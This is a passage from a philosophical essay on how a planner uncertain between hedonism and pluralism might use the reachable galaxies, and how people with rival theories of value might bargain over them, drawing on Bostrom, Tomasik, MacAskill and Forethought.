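If *h* is 0.01, the planner should choose hedonium only if their credence in hedonism is above 0.503. The wrong choice would lose about the same amount of value under either theory, so the planner should choose what the more likely theory favours. If *h* is 0.5, the credence has to be above 0.667, because choosing rich lives would lose only half the value even if hedonism were true.

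The example undervalues hedonium, since many pluralists count pleasure as a good. If pluralism gave hedonium a value of 0.5 instead of 0, and *h* were still 0.01, a credence of about 0.34 in hedonism would be enough to justify hedonium.

The planner could also divide the galaxies between the two plans. On linear views this gains nothing, just as mixing two goods that added up at a fixed rate gained nothing. With a credence of 0.6 in hedonism and *h* at 0.01, hedonium everywhere has an expected value of 0.60, while an even split has 0.50. A planner who dislikes gambling on a moral theory might still prefer the split, but neither theory includes the attitude to risk which that preference requires.

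This changes if value has a ceiling. Suppose that on both theories, the value of what we add is *s*/(*s* + 0.01), where *s* is the value the same plan would have on the linear scale. Putting one percent of the endowment to its best use then gets us halfway to the ceiling of 1.

| Plan | Expected value if both theories are linear | Expected value if both have ceilings |
|---|---|---|
| All hedonium | 0.60 | 0.59 |
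| Half of each | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| All rich lives | 0.41 | 0.70 |

If both theories have ceilings, the even split achieves almost all the value possible under either one. Filling every galaxy with rich lives does better than filling every galaxy with hedonium, even though the planner leans towards hedonism, because the number of galaxies partly makes up for how inefficiently rich lives produce pleasure. If only pluralism has a ceiling, the best plan uses about 7 percent of the galaxies for rich lives and the rest for hedonium, with an expected value of 0.91.

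On linear views, the planner can still hedge with a hybrid good. If delighted scholars scored 0.7 on each theory, they would be the best choice for anyone whose credence in hedonism was between about 0.3 and 0.7. But if value-efficiency is fat-tailed, a hybrid is unlikely to score close to 0.7 on either theory.

### Comparing the stakes

So far, the planner has assumed that losing everything of value if hedonism is true is as bad as losing everything of value if pluralism is true. If ten times as much is at stake on pluralism, hedonium is the better choice only when the credence in hedonism is above 0.91. If only a tenth as much is at stake on pluralism, a credence of just over 0.09 is enough. Neither theory provides a way to compare its units of value with the other's.

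*Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty* shows how easily the choice of units can determine which action seems best. Suppose you can help one human or two elephants, and you give equal credence to two theories. On one, all animals count equally, and on the other, an elephant counts for a quarter as much as a human. If helping the human is worth 1 on both theories, helping the elephants is worth either 2 or 0.5, which averages 1.25, so you should help the elephants. But if helping the elephants is worth 1 on both theories, helping the human averages 1.25, so an equally correct calculation favours helping the human.

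One solution is to look for something the theories agree about. *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), a book by MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, describes Abel, who is unsure whether pleasure, accomplishment or both have value. He is certain how to weigh them if both do, and on that theory one option produces pleasure worth 100 and another produces accomplishment worth 200. Abel can reasonably use the same numbers for the theories on which only pleasure or only accomplishment has value. If he thinks those two theories are equally likely, he should choose the accomplishment. If he instead gave each theory's best option a value of 100, the two options would rank equally.

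Abel's method suits a choice between hedonism and pluralism, because pluralists usually value pleasure. Suppose a unit of pleasure is worth 1 on both theories, and pluralism adds 3 for each unit of knowledge. Hedonium produces 100 units of pleasure, and rich lives produce one unit of pleasure and 100 of knowledge. Choosing rich lives loses 99 if hedonism is true, and choosing hedonium loses 201 if pluralism is true. The planner should therefore choose hedonium only if their credence in hedonism is above 0.67. More is at stake on pluralism here only because it recognises more kinds of good. The method doesn't work for Beth, another character in the book, who thinks that pleasure and accomplishment would be incomparable if both had value. She therefore can't use a theory that values both to compare the theories that value only one.

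Other methods give every theory the same influence, for instance by equalising the difference in value between each theory's best and worst options, or the variance of the values each theory assigns. *Moral Uncertainty* objects that these methods can't allow one theory to have more at stake than another. Its example is Meursault, who decides first that art has no value, then that other people's interests don't matter, and finally that his own happiness doesn't either. It seems possible that he sees less value in the world at each step. But if every theory must have equal stakes, then each time he stops valuing one thing, whatever he still values has to become more important, until he values nothing.

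Forethought has a similar objection to setting the value of the best possible future at 1 on every theory. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, the discovery would have cut a linear view's weight to less than a billionth of what it had been in choices whose effects were already known. It would be absurd to give a theory less weight because more turned out to be at stake on it.

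How the theories are compared can change which plan is better. Forethought compares a cautious plan, which very probably leads to a common-sense utopia, with an ambitious one that has a 70 percent chance of a near-best future, a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of dystopia. For a planner divided between linear and bounded views, the cautious plan is far better if all the theories agree on the values of extinction and the best future, and slightly better if they have equal variance. The ambitious plan is far better if the planner compares the theories in pairs, using what each pair agrees on. Forethought finds the equal-variance and pairwise methods the most plausible, and draws no firm conclusion about which plan to choose. It does think that linear views should probably carry more weight than bounded ones when every option is better than extinction.

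Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that following whichever theory is most likely, without comparing stakes, can lead to a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory you find at all credible. He finds that equalising variance can have the same result. A planner who makes many decisions over a long period therefore has good reason to try to compare stakes, even if the numbers are partly guesswork.

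### Reflecting before committing

A planner who can't settle these questions could put off the decision. Ord and others have called for a long reflection, a period in which a civilisation that has made itself safe would work out what is worth doing before doing anything irreversible.

Waiting ten million years would lose only about 0.2 percent of the endowment. For the planner with linear views, equal stakes and a credence of 0.6 in hedonism, acting now has an expected value of 0.6, and learning the truth first would raise that to 1. Spending ten million years on thought would therefore be worthwhile if it had more than about a 0.3 percent chance of revealing which theory is true.

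But this assumes that the civilisation survives and keeps its freedom to choose. With even a one in a million chance of destruction each year, it would have only a 37 percent chance of lasting a million years. It might be safer to settle enough places to survive any single disaster and leave the rest of the galaxies untouched. That would also keep people able to change course when they find a mistake, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy requires.

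Reflection could also go wrong. Forethought warns that the first people able to make their values permanent might do so without reflecting on them. If people instead let their values change freely, those values could drift into worthlessness, and a society obsessed with avoiding moral mistakes might become oppressive. Yudkowsky's essay raises the related problem that people need a standard to tell improvement from mere change, and they have only their current values to start from. If a million years of thought led everyone to want hedonium, a pluralist today might not be able to tell whether this was a discovery or a loss.

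People who reflect carefully might also reach different conclusions. MacAskill doubts that being human would be enough to make them agree. If the best future is a very small target, the preferences humans share are too imprecise to identify it, and something else would have to lead people to the same answer, such as much stronger arguments for the correct view. That might lead aliens and AI systems to the same answer too. Without it, a long reflection could end with several well-informed groups that still disagree.

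A participant in the discussion thread questioned whether people should aim for the best future, given how likely they are to miss it. He compared society to a ship in uncharted water and suggested improving the ship so that it reliably reaches better regions, even if it never finds the best one. On a linear view, this is the right policy if the better regions are good enough, because a guaranteed 20 percent of the best possible value is better than a one in ten chance of all of it and otherwise nothing. But people would still need some way to recognise a better future, and hedonists and pluralists would aim for different ones.

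## Can people with different theories of value share the endowment?

A planner who is unsure whether hedonism or pluralism is true can weigh them by how likely each is, but convinced hedonists and convinced pluralists can't settle their dispute that way. If they share power over the endowment, each side will accept a division only if it is better, by its own theory, than what it expects to get without a deal.

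### One galaxy kept back

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered an AI that works out what is morally right and then does it. If hedonistic utilitarianism turned out to be right, the AI might convert everything within reach, including us, into hedonium. In a passage that Häggström quotes, Bostrom suggested keeping a small preserve, "say the Milky Way", and letting the AI convert the rest. Humans and animals could flourish in the preserve for billions of years, and a hundred billion galaxies would still be used to produce pleasure.

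That number is too high. *A Map of the Universe* estimates that the observable universe has about 170 billion bright galaxies, which is a better fit for that number, but most of them are already out of reach. Ord's rounded figure for reachable galaxies is 20 billion, so the preserve would take one part in 20 billion of the endowment. The correction makes little difference to the argument. About three galaxies become unreachable every year, so a hedonist who gives one up loses about as much as by starting four months late.

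Häggström objected that it doesn't matter how small a fraction of the universe is spared. Sparing the Milky Way affects only what happens there, where it might mean 10²⁴ thriving beings instead of 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. He compared the appeal to the fraction to a murderer pleading that seven billion other people are still alive. Häggström shared Bostrom's preference for the preserve, but doubted that anyone who acted on it would be placing great weight on morality. His objection seems right if hedonism is true and one person decides everything, because on a linear view losing a galaxy is equally bad however many remain.

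In a bargain, though, hedonists get something in return. If they need other people's cooperation to reach the remaining galaxies, giving up the Milky Way is worthwhile as long as it raises their chance of getting the rest by more than one in 20 billion.

The other side gains a great deal only if a small share of the resources can largely satisfy their values. People who think that a common-sense utopia achieves most of the value possible would get nearly everything they want from a single galaxy. A linear pluralist would get one twenty-billionth of what they want, and would see the deal as an almost total defeat. The bargain would also work in reverse, with a linear pluralist getting all but one galaxy and a hedonist who thinks that the value of pleasure has a ceiling getting the remaining one for hedonium.

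### Ordinary values near home

The essay *Stratified Utopia* extends Bostrom's idea from one preserve to a series of shells around the Earth. At the centre, people would live much as they do now, but without factory farming or extreme poverty. Further out there would be societies of people with longer lives and redesigned bodies, then simulated worlds. The most distant galaxies would contain minds in states of optimised welfare and, furthest of all, matter arranged to serve ideals that we might not understand.

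Sharing the endowment relies on what the essay calls a happy coincidence. Ordinary values, such as raising children or visiting a sacred site, concern particular places, the near future and fairly small quantities of resources. People whose values are better satisfied the more resources they have usually don't mind where those resources are or how long it takes to reach them.

In the essay's model, one party values everything nearby at 100 and everything distant at 1, and the other party has the opposite tastes. If they split both kinds of resources evenly, each scores 50.5. If the first party takes everything nearby and the second everything distant, each scores 100. That division is the solution in two standard theories of bargaining.

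The essay puts the chance of such a future at about 5 percent, partly because people's tastes may change. Someone who now cares only about life on Earth might later want galaxies too, perhaps just to have more than a rival.

A commenter pointed out that some people's ideals are disasters by other people's standards. One person may see the natural world as full of suffering, while another thinks living under constant AI management would be torture. The essay's author replied that people who worry about suffering in nature usually care about its total amount, so they would care far more about what happens in distant galaxies. That is a good answer for people who add up suffering, but not for those who think a thing should exist nowhere, like the religious believer who regards a universe of euphoric nerve tissue as an abomination. The author also conceded that two groups may want the same sacred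 site for different buildings.

*Stratified Utopia* proposes stopping information from flowing inward, so that ordinary life doesn't seem trivial beside what is happening elsewhere. Pluralists who value knowledge should object, because people on Earth would not know what filled nearly all of their universe. This is uncomfortably close to life in Nozick's experience machine.

### Trading on differences

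Dividing the universe by distance is one form of moral trade, in which people make exchanges because they think the result is morally better. In a small example from Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so Bob starts recycling and Annie stops littering.

People dividing the endowment could trade wherever their tastes differ. Those who want rocky planets to live on could let others have the most beautiful nebulae. Impatient people could accept fewer resources in exchange for getting them sooner, leaving more for people willing to wait. Aliens may already have settled some distant galaxies, so someone who thinks value has an upper limit might give up several uncertain galaxies for one safe one.

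Some of these deals are possible only while people are uncertain. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes two great powers, each with an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources while the other falls back to one. If both care about the order of magnitude of what they own, the gamble is worth as much to each as a guaranteed 100 units, so agreeing in advance to take 5,000 each is far better. Two powers with linear views gain nothing from the deal, since the gamble averages about 5,000 units for each.

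Once one side has won, it has no reason to agree to share the endowment, so any agreement has to be made before then. This conflicts with the advice to reflect before committing. A civilisation that waits until it understands its values may have nobody left to bargain with, but people who bargain early may give up galaxies they later want.

Parties can also share the same resources. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagined deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, competing with animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them. If each side has an even chance of winning control, and values winning at 100, fighting has an expected value of 50 for each. They could instead remove 60 percent of the suffering animals, starting with the insects that the ecologists care about least, and keep the large, majestic species. If each side values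 this outcome at about 60, both do better than by fighting. Hedonists and objective list theorists could make a similar deal by sharing a society that is both blissful and wise.

### When both sides want as much as possible

A linear hedonist and a linear pluralist who don't mind which galaxies they get have much less to trade. Neither gains from swapping one galaxy for another, so they need a hybrid good, and even a perfect one would bring only limited gains.

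Suppose each side owns half the galaxies and sees no value in what the other would build. If each builds its favourite in its own galaxies, it gets half the value it would get from owning everything. Even a perfect hybrid in every galaxy could therefore only double the value for both sides. The same limit applies to a single planner with two equally weighted goods. If the hybrid is less than half as good as each side's favourite, they should keep their galaxies separate.

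Unequal shares don't make the deal much easier. A party with 1 percent of the galaxies could in principle gain a hundredfold from a perfect hybrid, but a partner with the other 99 percent would gain only about 1 percent. Each of a hundred equal parties could also gain up to a hundredfold, but only if a single use of resources were nearly ideal by a hundred different standards.

Similar values can make trade harder. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob both care about worship but believe in different gods, while Claudia cares mainly about the environment. Annie and Bob could probably each gain more by trading with Claudia than with each other, because no single act of worship would satisfy them both.

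Some people might refuse to share. Tomasik describes someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. A brain made from half the universe's matter would be only a quarter as valuable as one made from all of it, so this person would rather toss a coin for the whole universe.

### A good that everyone values a little

People with linear views can gain far more from trade if they all share a goal, even one that none of them cares much about. In Forethought's essay on moral public goods, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each could fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something that everyone values, such as hedonium or flourishing civilisations. Each person values their own simulations a thousand times as much as the shared good.

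Count one galaxy of the shared good as worth 1 to each owner, and a galaxy of their own simulations as worth 1,000.

| What the owners do | Value to one owner |
|---|---|
| Everyone pursues a private project | 1,000 |
| Everyone makes the shared good | 1,000,000 |
| Everyone else makes the shared good, but this owner doesn't | 1,000,999 |
| Only this owner makes the shared good | 1 |

If they all switch together, each gets a million galaxies of something worth a thousandth as much, which is a thousandfold gain. This works only if there are more than a thousand owners. With exactly a thousand they would break even. With fewer they would do better to keep their private projects, so a single ruler with the same tastes would fill all million galaxies with copies of himself.

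The example also assumes that there is one shared good. Suppose half the owners are hedonists and half are pluralists, and the pluralists think a galaxy of hedonium is half as good as a galaxy of rich lives. Everyone then values hedonium. If all million owners made it, the result would be worth 500,000 galaxies of rich lives to each pluralist. But if the pluralists made rich lives in their half while the hedonists made hedonium in theirs, it would be worth 750,000, so the pluralists would refuse to join. Pooling resources can move people from private projects to a moral cause, but people with different causes still face the problem of two linear parties.

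### Why people might not pay

Such agreements tend to fail because each owner gains 999 by keeping their own galaxy, whatever the others do, as the third row of the table shows. Forethought notes that Milton Friedman described the same problem with charity in 1962. People who are distressed by poverty benefit when anyone relieves it, so they may contribute too little unless they know that others will contribute too.

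The owners could sign a contract that takes effect only if everybody agrees, but one stubborn or confused person would block it. If only 90 percent have to agree, each owner has a reason to hope that the others will sign without them. Forethought modelled contracts of this kind. With a thousand people who value the shared good 1 percent as much as their private projects, the contract takes effect about a third of the time. With a hundred million people who value it 0.001 percent as much, it almost never does, although each would gain 900 times what they contributed.

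Applying the same model to the million galaxy owners gives a success rate of roughly 80 percent. Each owner's gain from a successful contract is also about 900 times what they give up, but in a smaller group each signature is more likely to decide the outcome. Even this figure is optimistic, because the model has another stable result in which nobody expects anyone else to sign, so nobody does.

Advanced technology might make free-riding worse. Someone who expected to be asked to help pay for a shared good could alter their own mind so that they no longer valued it. The organisers would leave them out because they would refuse to pay, and other people would fund what they had originally wanted. If everyone did this, nobody would be left to pay. Forethought therefore favours a government that can tax people and spend the money on goods they vote for.

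Another proposed solution is evidential cooperation in large worlds. The universe may contain many beings beyond our reach who reason much as we do. If so, your choice between the shared good and free-riding is evidence of what they will choose. Even a sole ruler would then have a reason to favour goods that many of these beings value. But this argument will persuade only people who think they should consider what their choices are evidence for, as well as what they cause, and philosophers disagree about that.

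Some preferences would make the arrangement fail even if everyone kept their promises. People who always spend a fixed share of their resources on moral causes would not spend more even if a deal made each unit of resources produce a million times as much of the shared good. Nationalists might prefer a smaller group. If they valued a benefit to their nation a hundred times as much as the universal good, they would do better to pool resources with a billion compatriots than with all ten billion people.

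Even a successful agreement might produce something worthless. Forethought mentions people cooperating to punish wrongdoers excessively, or to turn vast regions into nature preserves, which it would count as worth nothing. Humans might also agree to create only minds like their own when other minds could flourish more with the same resources.

### Threats, rulers and majorities

Some people might make threats instead of offers. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless Bob hands over some of his resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably wish Alice had never existed. A shared goal could make such threats easier, since someone could threaten a whole group with one thing they all hate.

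Threats that are carried out could ruin the future even if they used few resources. Suppose they take up 1 percent of the endowment, and a galaxy devoted to suffering does a hundred times as much harm as a well-used galaxy does good. If the other 99 percent is used well and is worth 99, the threats subtract 100, which makes the future worse than an empty universe. People with scruples are also less likely to make threats, so they may lose most of their resources to people without scruples. Little public research exists on preventing such threats, partly because writing about them might prompt people to make them.

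Bargains also reflect how much power each side has. Tomasik thinks this is unavoidable, because people won't accept less than they could expect to win by fighting. A theory with few powerful supporters will get a small share, however good its arguments. If only a handful of people own the endowment, there may be nobody among them who holds the correct view and can bargain for it.

Spreading power widely creates a different danger if decisions are made by majority vote. A majority could ban something that it has no use for but that a minority values highly. Hardly anyone in Inglis's survey wanted a world of constant bliss. Voters like these could outlaw hedonium in every galaxy, including those they had no plans for, and feel they had lost nothing. A government strong enough to tax free-riders would also be strong enough to enforce the ban.

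The timing of the bargain matters too. People who now want mainly comfort and security might accept those in exchange for letting others have the galaxies. Once they have all the comfort they can use, they will have less reason to make that trade.

Distance makes any agreement difficult to enforce. Tomasik calculates that delegates from across the Virgo Supercluster, travelling as signals, would need 110 million years to reach a meeting at its centre and report back. The inhabitants of a galaxy who had broken the agreement could also destroy any inspectors sent to check on them. Tomasik suggests settling everything before the first probes leave, either by assigning regions or by sending the same agreed mixture everywhere. With a mixture, members of every faction could live in each galaxy and monitor one another. But even a perfect agreement might not last if their descendants' values changed.

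### Every good, but in separate galaxies

Suppose hedonists, scholars and lovers of wilderness overcome all these obstacles and divide the universe peacefully. It will contain pleasure, knowledge and untouched nature, as a pluralist might wish. But the amount of each will depend on how much power the group that values it had, while a pluralist would want it to depend on how much each good is worth.

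Different goods may also end up in separate minds. Suppose one party values only pleasure, another values only knowledge, and each owns 50 of 100 galaxies. If minds that have both pleasure and knowledge produce only 40 percent as much of each good as specialised minds do, filling all 100 galaxies with them would give each party the equivalent of 40 galaxies instead of 50, so both would refuse. Each party would instead fill its own 50 galaxies with minds specialised in the good it values, and no mind would have both.

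A pluralist who adds up the goods would agree with them. On the radical hybrid theory, though, the bargain would have produced nothing of value, because none of the parties wanted the combined lives for their own sake and so none would have asked for them.

Pluralists would therefore need to take part themselves, since having one party for each good on their list is not enough. If they received a third of the galaxies, they could fill them with delighted researchers. That would almost completely satisfy someone who thinks we would soon have enough such lives, but a linear pluralist would still lose two thirds of what they hoped for.

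Someone who values variety has more reason to like a bargain, because parties with different tastes will build different things. But if ten parties each repeated their favourite life, the universe would contain only ten kinds of life. On the Saturation View, that universe would be almost as limited as one filled with copies of a single life.

A peaceful division might still have a value that a planner's ideal universe would lack. Many pluralists count autonomy among the basic goods, and people who freely agree to a division exercise it, even if none of them would have chosen the result alone. But this applies only to the people who made the agreement, not to the minds in the hedonium galaxies or to people born later on an Earth where nobody was allowed to know what lay beyond it.
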